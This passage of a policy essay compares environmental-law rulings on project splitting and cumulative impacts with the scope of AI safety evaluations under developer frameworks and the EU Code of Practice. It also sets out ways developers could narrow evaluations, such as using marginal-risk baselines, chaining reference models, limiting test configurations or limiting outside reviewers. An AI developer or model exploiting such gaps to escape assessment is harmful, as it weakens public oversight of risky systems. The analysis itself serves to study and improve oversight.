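| Six developers each plant 65 hectares in the same year | 65 hectares | No |

The bog ends up under trees in all four cases. A lower threshold would catch these plots, but developers could respond with smaller ones. If the threshold were 50 hectares, for instance, eight plots of 49 hectares would cover 392 hectares, and each would fall below it. The rule would need to count all recent planting on the bog, whoever did it.

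The six developers may not know each other, and each plantation could make money without the others, so a test of dependence between the parts would count them as six separate projects. Under the Court's test, however, a state could exempt a whole class of small projects only if those projects, taken together, were not likely to have significant effects.

A project can also start below a threshold and then grow past it. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, peat extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. By 1996, when someone first asked whether it needed one, it covered more than 50 hectares.

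Ireland later lowered the thresholds to 50 hectares for new forest and 30 for peat in its 2001 regulations (available on vLex, a legal database), which FAO, the United Nations food agency, describes as a response to the ruling. The European Commission's *June infringements package* (2026) announced that it was taking Ireland back to court over inadequate enforcement. The state-owned peat company had stopped cutting, and Ireland's environmental agency had acted against private commercial sites of more than 50 hectares. But local authorities were not dealing with the illegal cutting that continued, especially on smaller sites, so sites that had once been exempt by law were still mostly exempt in practice. According to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat extraction* (2026), operators without the required permits export 370,000 tonnes of peat a year,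 worth about €40 million.

### Madrid's ring road

In January 2005, Madrid's city council approved works on the M-30, the city's ring road, as part of a plan to rebuild almost all of it. Several sections would go underground, including four consecutive ones. The council had split the plan into 15 sub-projects. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of existing road. Only one sub-project was longer than that, although the plan as a whole far exceeded the limit. Ecologistas en Acción, an environmental group, sued.

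In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the council argued, as part of its defence, that the directive covered motorways, express roads and roads but did not mention *urban* roads. It also argued that its works were refurbishment, whereas the directive listed construction. The CJEU rejected both arguments. It held that a road inside a city can still be an express road, and that refurbishment counts as construction if its size and the way it is carried out make it equivalent. The ruling mattered because the directive required an assessment for building any express road, however short.

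The council also said the plan would reduce congestion and accidents without adding capacity. By some estimates, traffic would rise by nearly 25%. The Court held that an assessment must consider the use of the finished road as well as the building work, and that a project's expected benefits are irrelevant to whether it needs one. An assessment exists partly to test such expectations, so a sponsor cannot use them as a reason to skip it.

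The project had been divided into 15 parts, and the Court repeated that splitting must not allow projects to escape assessment when their combined effects are likely to be significant. It left the Spanish court to decide whether these parts belonged together, based in particular on how close they were, how similar they were and how they interacted. Parts can interact without depending on each other. A tunnel might be worth building alone because it relieves a junction, but still send more cars into the next section. An independent utility test could treat the tunnel and that section as separate, while a court applying the Madrid test would have a reason to join them. However, the Court did not say how much interaction is enough, and any two sections of a ring road interact to some degree.

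The council said it had never meant to avoid the directive, and the Court did not need to decide whether that was true. The ruling came too late to change much. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* notes that the road was almost complete.

In *Commission v Spain* (2011), the CJEU later ruled against Spain over projects to widen or upgrade another road near Madrid, the M-501. Spain had defended the work as a safety improvement, according to Transport & Environment's *Motorway to go?*, and claimed to have assessed the project adequately, but the Court rejected both arguments.

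### An airport permit without building work

The CJEU reached the limit of this approach in *Brussels Hoofdstedelijk Gewest and Others v Vlaams Gewest* (2011). Brussels Airport had operated for decades but had needed an environmental permit only since 1999. When its first five-year permit was about to expire, the Flemish authorities renewed it without an assessment. They refused the airport's request to expand onto more land, so the decision covered only continued operation. The neighbouring Brussels region and several residents argued that running a large airport affects the environment even when nothing is being built.

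The Court did not dispute that, but held that a "project" means works or other physical interventions, and renewing a permit involves neither. The opponents cited an earlier ruling that mechanical cockle fishing was a project, but the judges replied that cockle fishing physically changes the sea bed. They acknowledged that they normally read the directive broadly, but said its broad purpose could not override the legislature's clear wording.

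This is consistent with the Madrid ruling, though one ruling widens the duty to assess and the other limits it. Building work triggers an assessment, which must then cover the use of what is built, but use alone does not trigger one. On that reasoning, an airport that handled more flights on the same runways would not need an assessment under this directive, even if its neighbours noticed a large difference.

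The Court added an exception for work that had escaped assessment earlier. The opponents said that the airport had altered its infrastructure since the directive took effect. If so, and if the permit was one stage in approving those alterations, the Belgian court had to ensure that they were assessed before the permit was granted. A sponsor therefore cannot avoid assessment by building first and later claiming that it only wants to continue operating.

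If a rule for AI models copied the Court's definition, it would cover further training, which changes the model itself, but not a new scaffold or longer reasoning time.

In June 2026, California's Supreme Court gave more weight to how a facility is used. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) requires public agencies to prepare an environmental impact report before carrying out or approving a project that may have significant effects. It exempts minor alterations to existing facilities if they involve "negligible or no expansion" of use. A state agency had applied this exemption to a plan to convert a dormant oil well to inject about 12,600 gallons of treated wastewater into the ground each day, with little or no change to the machinery. An appeals court had agreed because the risk of environmental harm was negligible.

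The Supreme Court reversed that decision, as explained in CEQA Developments' *Tantalizing Tautology* (2026), a law firm blog article. The exemption depends on how much the nature or degree of the use changes, not on the agency's view of the risk. Otherwise, the agency would have to do a small environmental review to decide whether a review was necessary.

The court sent the case back without deciding whether the well qualified for the exemption. Justice Kruger agreed with the result but pointed out that "negligible" has to be measured against something. She suggested comparing projects with the exemption's own examples, such as adding a bicycle lane to a street or turning a house into an office. CEQA Developments objects that the well would have saved hundreds of miles of heavy truck trips a week, and that strict state rules already protected the groundwater. If so, a full review would add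 cost and delay, and the agency would learn little from it.

### A building the university planned to fill later

The University of California had tried to use the same exemption four decades earlier. In February 1985, it bought a 354,000-square-foot office building in the Laurel Heights neighbourhood of San Francisco for its medical campus in the city. It first claimed that the purchase needed no report because it involved an existing building with negligible or no expansion of use. It changed its position after deciding to move pharmacy research laboratories, which used toxic chemicals and radioactive materials, into the building.

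Only about 100,000 square feet was available at first. The state transportation department rented half the building under a lease that ran until 1990, with an option to stay until 1995. The university's report covered the laboratories that would move in immediately and left out the other 254,000 square feet. The university's governing board, the Regents, argued that it had not formally approved any use for that space.

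In *Laurel Heights Improvement Assn. v. Regents of University of California* (1988), the Supreme Court of California unanimously rejected this argument. A report is supposed to inform a decision, so an agency must study the effects before it decides. The court recognised that an early study may be speculation, while a late one comes after money and staff have been committed to the project. It added that the risk of studying the effects too late may be greater when an agency reviews its own project.

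To balance these risks, the court adopted a two-part test. A report must cover a later phase if:

1. the later phase is a reasonably foreseeable consequence of the initial project, and
2. it will probably change the scope or nature of the initial project or its environmental effects.

If the later phase fails either part, the agency can leave it out for now, but must study it before approving it.

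The university's own documents settled the first part.

| Document | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Pharmacy dean's letter, May 1985 | He asked the chancellor to confirm that the building would be committed to basic research |
| Chancellor's reply, November 1985 | At least 80% of the full building would go to academic units related mainly to biomedical research |
| Chancellor's newsletter, March 1986 | The best use of the whole site would be as a biomedical research facility |
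| Planning committee minutes, May 1986 | The dean confirmed this use, after someone raised a concern that the draft report omitted it |
| The environmental report and its replies to the public | The university would occupy the whole building, and the number of people would rise from 460 to 860 |

The Regents replied that only they could approve the plans, so letters and statements from a dean or chancellor did not count. The court held that the substance of the evidence mattered more than its source. The second part of the test was easily met, since the university would occupy three and a half times as much space and the number of people would nearly double.

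The court required the university to describe the likely activities and their effects in general terms, even though its plans were uncertain. The university could add detail in later reports, and did not have to commit itself to a particular use or study an idea that was only "a gleam in a planner's eye". The court cited an earlier case in which an oil company would build a pipeline only if its well proved productive. The pipeline was part of the plan from the start, so the report on the well should have discussed it.

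The Laurel Heights test depends on what the first phase is likely to lead to, so it covers some projects that the independent utility test can miss. The first laboratories, like the first enlarged lock on the Mississippi, would have been useful even if nothing had followed. If the Laurel Heights test were applied to the invented holiday assistant, the developer's launch plan would be relevant evidence. If the payment tool were scheduled to go live a month after release, the developer could hardly call payments speculative, even if no executive had given final approval.

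The court let existing work in the laboratories continue but barred any expansion until the university had completed a proper report. According to the newsletter The Planning Report (1992), the university produced a new six-volume report, and opponents challenged that too. The dispute was back before the Supreme Court of California almost five years after the first ruling.

### Foreseeable projects that agencies could review separately

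Later courts have narrowed the first part of the test. In the California Court of Appeal's *Banning Ranch Conservancy v. City of Newport Beach* (2012), a city had planned a park beside land where a developer wanted to build homes and shops. The city's report on the park did not treat the development as part of the project. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court accepted that the development was foreseeable and would probably benefit from the park's road improvements. The court still allowed separate reviews, because agencies may separately review projects that "have different proponents, serve different purposes, or can be implemented independently".

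The ruling depends on the difference between a project that is merely foreseeable and one that is a foreseeable consequence of the project under review. The city could foresee the development, but the park was not the reason for it. This limit is sensible because otherwise a report on a park might have to cover every pending application nearby.

The last factor on the court's list, independent implementation, is harder to reconcile with Laurel Heights. If it were enough by itself, the university could have argued that its first laboratories did not need the rest of the building. The two rulings fit together better if courts consider all three factors, because the university sponsored both phases and planned the same kind of research in each. CEQA Developments' *Fourth District Applies CEQA's Murky Piecemealing Tests to Reject Project Definition Challenge* (2013) criticizes such vague concepts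 for producing decisions that are tied closely to their facts and give the next agency little guidance.

Several actions may not count as one project even when they share a sponsor and a programme. Santa Cruz County changed its zoning rules through a series of ordinances, including one on hotels and one on signs. An appeals court upheld a ruling that the county's reform effort was not a single project, according to CEQA Developments' *Sixth District Rejects Piecemealing and Other CEQA Challenges to Ordinances* (2017).

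Two recent cases concern how much environmental review an agency can postpone when it approves a broad plan. San Diego wanted to remove a 30-foot height limit from part of the city, and studied how taller buildings would affect views and neighbourhood character. It left noise, air quality, wildlife and other effects to reviews of individual buildings. An appeals court ruled this unlawful, according to CEQA Developments' *High-Rise Anxiety* (2025).

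In February 2026, another appeals court let the town of Tiburon approve a housing plan without a detailed study of a site the town had marked for future homes. CEQA Developments explains that a report on a general plan need not analyze specific sites. Nobody had proposed a building there, and CP&DR, a California planning publication, reports that the court thought a detailed study would be premature and unlikely to produce meaningful analysis. Tiburon had left out details that did not yet exist, unlike San Diego, which had left out whole categories of harm it could have studied in general terms.

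The ban on splitting also does not automatically apply to other laws. In 2025, a California appeals court considered preliminary ground tests for a large water project in the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. A separate law requires agencies to certify that such projects are consistent with the official plan for the Delta. Perkins Coie explains that the court refused to apply CEQA's ban to this certification because an environmental report informs officials before they approve a project, while the certification comes afterwards. Anyone who wants a new review requirement to prevent splitting should therefore write the ban into it.

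## Cumulative impacts and the narrowing of American environmental review

The bans on splitting apply when several reviews cover what is really one project. But projects with different owners, purposes and dates can still do serious harm together, as the pasture clearances in the Burren did. American lawyers call this combined effect a cumulative impact. Truly separate projects each keep their own review, unlike the parts of a split project, which the agency must review together. But when the agency decides whether a new project would do significant harm, it must count the effects of the others.

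In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), an environmental group asked for a single impact statement on coal mining across the northern Great Plains. The Supreme Court refused because the government had proposed individual mines and a national leasing programme, but no plan for the region. The ruling requires an agency to consider the combined effects only of proposals that are before it at the same time. By itself, this duty does not cover mines that are already operating or mines that a company will propose next year. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) cites the ruling as an early rule against segmentation.

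In its 1978 regulations, the Council on Environmental Quality defined cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to "other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carried them out. Agencies had to consider this total when they judged whether an action was significant, so a project with small effects could need a full impact statement if the combined effect was significant.

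### A new airport near Zion National Park

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Grand Canyon Trust v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2002) depended on this definition. St. George, Utah, about 25 miles from Zion National Park, had outgrown its airport and wanted to build a larger one at a new site. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote an environmental assessment, found no significant impact and approved the airport in January 2001.

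To measure the noise over the park, the FAA compared forecasts for 2008 with the old airport and with the new one. It expected 48 flights a day to use established routes over or near the park with the old airport, and 54 with the new one. Another 250 flights a day already crossed the area to or from other airports. The FAA concluded that the new airport would add only about 2% to the traffic.

The table uses the FAA's own figures for daily flights on these routes and changes only the baseline.

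| Baseline | Flights added in 2008 | Flights added in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The old airport in the same year | 6 | 2 |
| The old airport at the time of the study (31 flights) | 23 | 38 |
| No airport at St. George | 54 | 69 |
| No aircraft over the park | 304 | 319 |

The last row assumes that the 250 other flights stay constant, which probably understates the total.

With the FAA's baseline, the effect almost disappears by 2018, even though flights from St. George have more than doubled since the study. The FAA expected the old airport to grow nearly as much as the new one, so its baseline already included most of the growth. How much noise moving the airport would add is a reasonable question, but the comparison that answers it cannot show how noisy the park would be.

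The Grand Canyon Trust, an environmental group, argued that the FAA needed to know the total noise, and the court agreed. The FAA had dismissed cumulative impacts in a single sentence and never added up the noise from St. George, the other flights, air tours and the planned expansion of nearby airports. Zion was one of nine national parks that the National Park Service had given the highest priority for protection from aircraft noise. Background noise there was often in the low 20s of decibels, while aircraft passing directly overhead reached 45 to 65. According to expert testimony in the case, an increase of 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud.

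The court accepted that the FAA might have produced "a splendid incremental analysis", but held that nobody could tell from it whether another 2% would matter on top of the existing noise. It quoted a 1972 ruling that one more factory in a polluted area may be the straw that breaks the camel's back. The court did not find that the noise would be significant.

The FAA had argued that it only needed to consider projects "inextricably intertwined" with the airport, a test that would have excluded an expansion at Las Vegas and proposed airports at two other towns. The court replied that the test concerns which projects belong in the same impact statement and does not allow an agency to ignore the total noise. The FAA also cited official guidance that agencies may use the option of doing nothing as a benchmark. The court did not reject the benchmark but held that the FAA still had to consider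 the total noise.

The FAA then spent almost four years on a full impact statement, with a noise study that covered 9,200 square miles. The FAA's *Record of Decision* (2006) projected that in 2010, with the old airport, aircraft noise would exceed the existing background level for an average of 132 minutes a day across the points studied in the park. The new airport would add less than one minute. By another measure, people would hear aircraft for less time, because a longer runway would allow the local airline to replace propeller planes with jets.

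The FAA approved the airport again, largely because the airport's own contribution to the noise was so small. The full study gave the public a much better picture of noise in the park, but the 132-minute figure would have been more useful in a decision about all flights over Zion, most of which were unrelated to St. George.

### The regulations from 2020 to 2025

The Council deleted its definition of cumulative impact in 2020, during the first Trump administration. The Biden administration restored it in 2022 and kept it in a 2024 revision. Under the second Trump administration, the Council's withdrawal of all its NEPA regulations took effect on April 11, 2025. Paterson reports that the Council reminded agencies that the relevant section of the statute "does not employ the term 'cumulative effects'". According to Kranz and Perls, the Council's guidance directs agencies to avoid the concept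 in their own rules.

The rescission of the Council's regulations removed the main basis for the Zion ruling. Neither side in that case had questioned the Council's authority to issue them. But the D.C. Circuit also wrote that, even without the regulations' definitions, it would be hard to understand how an agency could rule out significant harm without evaluating existing noise. Some of the rulings it cited did not depend on the regulations either. A court could therefore still require a similar analysis under the statute alone, unless the Supreme Court has ruled that out.

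### An 88-mile railway and the oil it would carry

The Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling came seven weeks after the rescission took effect. It concerned a proposed railway from the Uinta Basin in Utah to the national rail network. The line was meant mainly to carry waxy crude oil to distant refineries, many on the Gulf Coast, so that companies could produce more oil in the basin.

The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages including appendices. It studied how the line itself would affect water, wildlife, noise and land use. It also estimated the number of new wells and some of the emissions from refining the oil, but did not examine drilling and refining in detail. The Board approved the line in December 2021.

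An appeals court overturned the approval in 2023. It reasoned that the Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its transport benefits, so the Board needed to know about the harm from the oil.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on two grounds. The first was that the Board had to address "only the effects of the 88-mile railroad line", according to the majority opinion, excerpted on the law firm Rieders Travis' page *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. The wells and refineries were separate projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that the Board did not have to study them just because they were foreseeable, or even because they would not happen without the railway. An agency may still have to consider a project's own effects when they occur far away, such as run-off that flows down a river and harms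 fish many miles from the site.

The second ground was that judges should defer to an agency's choice of scope if it falls within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Agencies may still study more than the minimum.

Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. A railway generally has to carry whatever freight its customers bring, so the Board could not have rejected the line because of the oil, and information about the effects of drilling and refining could not have changed its decision. Under this reasoning, an agency that could reject a project because of such effects might still have to study them.

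The outcome looks very different from *Thomas v. Peterson*, in which the Forest Service had to study a road together with the timber it was meant to reach. One difference is that the Forest Service controlled both the road and the timber sales, while the Board had no authority over oil wells. The same physical connection can therefore lead to a wide or narrow review, depending on how the government divides responsibility among its agencies.

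### How much of the duty survives

*Seven County* was not directly about cumulative impact. The new wells would have been consequences of the railway, whereas cumulative impact also includes projects that would go ahead anyway. But if an agency can leave out the wells that a railway is meant to serve, it seems to have an even stronger case for leaving out unrelated projects.

Scholars disagree about how much *Seven County* changed. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* (Lazarus, 2025) calls the ruling a "sea change". Environmental plaintiffs had lost all 17 of the Supreme Court's earlier NEPA cases, but Lazarus writes that no court had ever suggested that agencies could exclude practically all effects upstream and downstream of a project. Paterson sees a direct conflict between the ruling and the old definition of cumulative impacts, which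 counted other projects "regardless of what agency" carried them out. He reports that in September 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that *Seven County* had overridden the circuit's own 2017 requirement to analyse emissions from burning the gas that a pipeline delivers.

*The Future of NEPA Review* (Page, Pidot and colleagues, 2025) is the transcript of a panel discussion that included lawyers from both sides of the case. Fred Wagner, who had represented the railway's supporters, called the ruling a very big deal and expected lawyers to cite it for decades. Justin Pidot, a former general counsel of the Council, asked whether it was "more of a sideshow than the main event", since much of it repeated existing law and the government was planning more radical changes. James McElfish of the Environmental Law Institute pointed out that the Court had cited its older rulings that agencies must take a "hard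 look" at environmental effects, and had not rejected them.

Kirti Datla of Earthjustice, who had represented the environmental groups, thought the ruling was unclear. The Court criticised the appeals court for showing too little deference but did not identify which part of that court's decision was too demanding. That makes it hard for an agency to know what it can now leave out of a review. The Congressional Research Service describes the ruling only as a potential departure from cumulative analysis.

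Some of this uncertainty may come from treating cumulative impact as a single duty. The 250 daily flights already crossing Zion are part of the environment in which visitors would hear the new airport. A court could require the FAA to count those flights when it studies the airport itself, and this would be consistent with *Seven County*. The planned expansion at Las Vegas is a separate future project, and the FAA would now have a good argument for ignoring it. If courts accept this distinction, agencies will still have to consider existing harm but can often disregard harm from other planned projects.

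The Supreme Court assumed that other agencies would review the separate projects. Kranz and Perls object that the Court gave no evidence for this assumption, and that more projects may become exempt from review. Even if every project is reviewed separately, there may be no one adding up the results. In the invented example of six developers who each plant 65 hectares of the same bog, each review could find a small loss without anyone noticing that almost the whole bog would disappear.

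### Delay, lawsuits and effects outside an agency's control

Critics of broad reviews can point to the length of impact statements and the time they take. According to official data that Lazarus cites, the average full impact statement was more than 600 pages long and took between four and five years. Page and colleagues cite two studies with averages of 4.2 and 5.1 years. In 2023, Congress set general limits of 150 pages and two years. The Board's railway statement was about four times the new page limit, not counting its appendices.

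Lawsuits can make reviews longer, because a cautious agency will include any effect that a court might ask about. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025) argues that litigation has widened reviews over time, which has prolonged them and raised costs. Lawyers who had worked for mining interests, writing for Bloomberg Law, cited an Alaskan gold mine that began production 17 years late because of NEPA delays and litigation. They chose that mine to support their argument, so it is weak evidence about the typical project.

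The averages describe only full impact statements, while most federal actions get a lighter review. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) calls the law one of the most frequently litigated federal environmental statutes, but notes that it applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year. Many lawsuits could still affect only a small share of those actions.

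The Supreme Court went beyond the figures on length and delay, writing that NEPA had led to "fewer and more expensive railroads, airports, wind turbines, transmission lines" and other projects, and to fewer jobs. Lazarus points out that the Court cited no evidence for these claims. They may still be true, but a study that finds an average of 4.2 years does not show how many projects were abandoned, or how much of the delay came from financing, design changes or other permits.

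Critics also argue that agencies shouldn't study effects they can do nothing about. This argument is strongest in a case like the railway, where the Board had no power over the wells and could not lawfully have refused the line because of them. But an impact statement also informs the public and other parts of government, who may be able to act on effects the agency cannot prevent. McElfish noted that the Supreme Court had earlier recognised this as one of the law's two main purposes.

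Lazarus defends disclosure mainly because he thinks agencies regularly change their plans to reduce harm once they have found it, though they may be reluctant to look for it. The second St. George review offers some support. The Federal Aviation Administration found that the new airport would add much more noise at Little Black Mountain, a site 1.5 miles away with about 800 rock carvings, and designed flight paths to go around it. Even so, the agency forecast about two and a half more hours of aircraft noise above the background level there each day. The added noise was a direct effect of the airport, though, so a careful review could have found it without studying any other project.

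Kranz and Perls accept that broad reviews have frustrated sponsors, including those of environmentally useful projects. But they warn that agencies may face more lawsuits, other opposition, and ultimately longer delays if they cut reviews and public comment too sharply.

### Marginal risk in AI safety frameworks

AI developers face the same choice of baseline when a rival has already released a dangerous model. A developer can measure the total risk from its own model or only the marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to the risk from those already available. Measuring only marginal risk resembles the FAA's comparison with the old airport.

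Google DeepMind allows this comparison in the current version of its framework. When it judges whether a model's remaining misuse risk is acceptable, it considers, among other factors, "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models". Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

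Google does not list this factor for deployment decisions about AI research or misalignment. That makes sense because a criminal can switch to a rival's model, but a rival's model does not make a misaligned Google model less dangerous. For every type of threshold, however, Google may accept security for model weights that matches what others apply to similar models. Google could therefore meet this standard with poor security if the rest of the industry also protects its models poorly.

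OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar provision with more conditions. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting, allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

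There is a good case for such clauses. If anyone can download a model that gives dangerous help with biology, a second company prevents little harm by blocking the same answers, and its restrictions may hinder legitimate researchers. A company that alone holds back a useful product also loses customers to less careful rivals. Google writes in its framework that some safeguards will protect society effectively only if all the relevant developers adopt them.

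Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In an invented example, four companies release equally capable models one after another, and a determined attacker tries every model available. Each model's safeguards have an independent 10% chance of failing against the attacker.

| Release | Chance that at least one model helps the attacker | Risk added by this release |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10.0% | 10.0 points |
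| Model B | 19.0% | 9.0 points |
| Model C | 27.1% | 8.1 points |
| Model D | 34.4% | 7.3 points |

If each company may add up to 10 points of risk, all four can release their models, and the attacker's chance of success more than triples. Model D is exactly as dangerous as model A, but it appears safer because it came last. In practice, a trick that defeats one model often works on others, so the total would rise more slowly. But the later models would then appear to add even less risk.

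In the earlier example of six small releases, one developer could solve the problem by measuring from the last model it had fully evaluated. That does not work here because the baseline also includes other companies' models. Even a strict developer would miss most of the total if it measured only its own releases.

The clauses can also weaken safeguards over time. Suppose one company blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 60%. Under OpenAI's conditions, the first company could not go below 60%, but it might drop to 65% if it judged this would add little overall risk. Google's clause has no such minimum. A third company could then point to both models as evidence that weaker protection had become normal.

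Google treats other companies' models as one factor among several, so it could also estimate the total risk from all available models. The FAA had radar records to study traffic over Zion, whichever airport the planes came from, but Google has no comparable record of how often other companies' safeguards fail.

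## What current AI rules say about scope

Google and OpenAI wrote their own clauses on marginal risk, and developers wrote most of the rules in the AI cases from 2025 and 2026. Governments have since begun to set some of the terms. The European Union has the most detailed rules on scope. California and New York mainly require developers to publish rules and follow them, and the White House has agreed on voluntary commitments with six companies.

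### Versions and set-ups under the EU's code of practice

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which means large-scale harm from abilities that only the most advanced models have. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce the risks, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains one way to do so. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

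For risk assessment, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) normally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that are widely used. A developer that sells a stronger version therefore cannot base its assessment on an early checkpoint alone.

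Appendix 3.2, on configuration, requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting scaffolds, tools and computing power. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant criminals could get out of the model, and it must match the expected use, with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Expected use includes any product the developer has planned or considered for the model, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model.

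Under this standard, the developer of the invented holiday assistant would have to test it with the payment tool turned on, even if the tool were due to launch a month later. The Code may go further here than *Laurel Heights*, because it covers products that a developer has merely "considered", while *Laurel Heights* did not require the university to study an idea that was still too vague to be a plan.

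Under the standard, a hacking test of Grok 4.20's single agent alone would not be enough, because the product also had a multi-agent mode at launch, unless xAI had good evidence that the multi-agent mode was no stronger. It is less clear whether OpenAI's biology test of GPT-5.3-Codex without a browser would meet the standard, because the test matched the product's default setting but not the stronger one that users could choose.

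A developer must send the EU's AI Office a model report with all the results that matter for understanding the risks, and explain how scores compare across versions and test settings. If xAI had run multi-agent tests and left them out of its public card, this rule would require it to send the results to the AI Office. The public may see much less, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

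Under the Code, "state of the art" means the forefront of research, beyond ordinary best practice. But the Code doesn't set a token limit or a number of attempts, the settings that most affected scores in the scaffold experiments. It requires "adequate" computing budgets and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Two competent evaluators could read it and choose token limits as far apart as the 2.5 million and 50 million that AISI compared.

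### When a change requires a new assessment

Measure 1.2 of the Code sets out two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computing power in use, or access to tools. The developer must do a full assessment before the model first goes on the market and again whenever it has to update its model report.

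The lighter tests do not have to meet the elicitation standard in Appendix 3, which makes them practical to run often. But a quick automated test with a small budget may miss the improvement it is meant to detect, and the developer may then never reach the stage at which the stricter standard applies.

Measure 7.6 requires an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. The examples of such grounds include:

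- a material change in the model's abilities, such as through more training, new tools or more computing power in use
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- better test methods, or other evidence that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

The first example covers cases that Google's framework and the Brussels Airport ruling would not. Under the Code, giving a model a browser or a longer reasoning mode can be enough, even without further training.

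The Code also treats a material change in abilities as a reason to think the old case no longer holds, whereas Google's current framework makes the change and the failure of the old case separate conditions. A signatory to the Code could still argue that its old evaluation remained valid after a large improvement, but it would have to explain why one of the Code's listed examples did not apply.

If a developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update and a full assessment before offering the changed model to customers. The Deep Think upgrade of February 2026 would probably have triggered this requirement, since it brought a large improvement in reasoning. If so, Google would have had to finish its assessment of the new version before February 12. Google published its model card a week later, but that does not show a breach, because the card is separate from the report to the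 AI Office. The AI Office can also let a developer send the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and promptly sends an interim version.

For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will be on the market within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". The deadline limits how long small changes can build up without a full assessment. The deadline does not apply to a cheaper model that is not among the developer's most capable, even if that model has improved considerably.

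Another rule resembles the expiry conditions that Staufer and colleagues proposed. In each model report, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would fail, and it must update the report if any of them occurs. A developer that listed adding a terminal as one of these conditions would find it hard to add one later without a new assessment.

### The exemption for similar models

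Appendix 2.2 lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". For the new model to count as similarly safe or safer, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on any relevant quick benchmark, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The developer must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

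The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro was no better than Gemini 3 Pro at changing people's beliefs, so it might have qualified for the exemption on manipulation. It was better at hacking, so Google would have had trouble claiming it for that risk. A small, cheap model such as Gemini 3 Flash is a more natural candidate.

The exemption mostly reduces outside scrutiny. It removes the developer's duty to have outsiders evaluate the model before release and to give them access afterwards, along with the requirements for the six-monthly update and the public summary. It does not expressly remove the developer's duty to carry out its own full assessment before the model goes on sale, although the developer need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate".

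A reference model normally needs a full assessment of its own, but the Code also accepts any model that was on the market before July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without publishing tests for weapons or hacking. It could in principle use GPT-4.1 as a reference model, even though outsiders have never seen the results that would show how safe it was.

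The exemption also lets developers chain comparisons. After a developer completes its own assessment of a model that qualified by comparison, the appendix does not prohibit using that model as the reference for the next one. Outsiders might then have evaluated only the first model in the chain. Requiring every reference model to have had an outside evaluation would prevent this.

### Outside evaluators and the developer's own products

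Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires qualified outsiders who do not depend on the developer for money or management to evaluate a model before release. The Code exempts models that are similarly safe or safer, and developers that searched early but could not find a suitable evaluator. Its example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

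These outsiders work to the same elicitation standard as the developer's staff, and the developer must give them adequate access, information and time. That should prevent a developer from showing outsiders only an early version with no tools. But the appendix does not state who chooses the questions or the period under review. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only one week of the July 2026 incident. A developer could probably impose a similar limit on an evaluation unless the limit made the result clearly inadequate.

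Measure 3.5 requires the developer to keep monitoring the model after release. If the developer sells products built on the model, the monitoring must cover the model inside those products. An adequate number of outside evaluators must also have free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They can publish their findings, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. Because outsiders can choose their own tests, this access is one of the Code's strongest checks on scope, but it comes only after customers have the model.

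### One model from first training run to retirement

These duties all apply to a "model", so a developer might avoid them by calling each update a new, small model or by splitting its training into stages. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) largely prevent this. In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large initial training run, and everything the same developer later does to it, before or after release, counts as work on the same model.

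In a hypothetical example, a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for initial training and 3 × 10²⁴ for post-training before release. Neither stage reaches the threshold of 10²⁵, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the presumption of systemic risk applies. The developer must also keep assessing the risk for as long as the model exists. Adding the stages together resembles the American rule on connected actions but is easier to apply, because nobody has to decide whether each stage would have been useful without the others.

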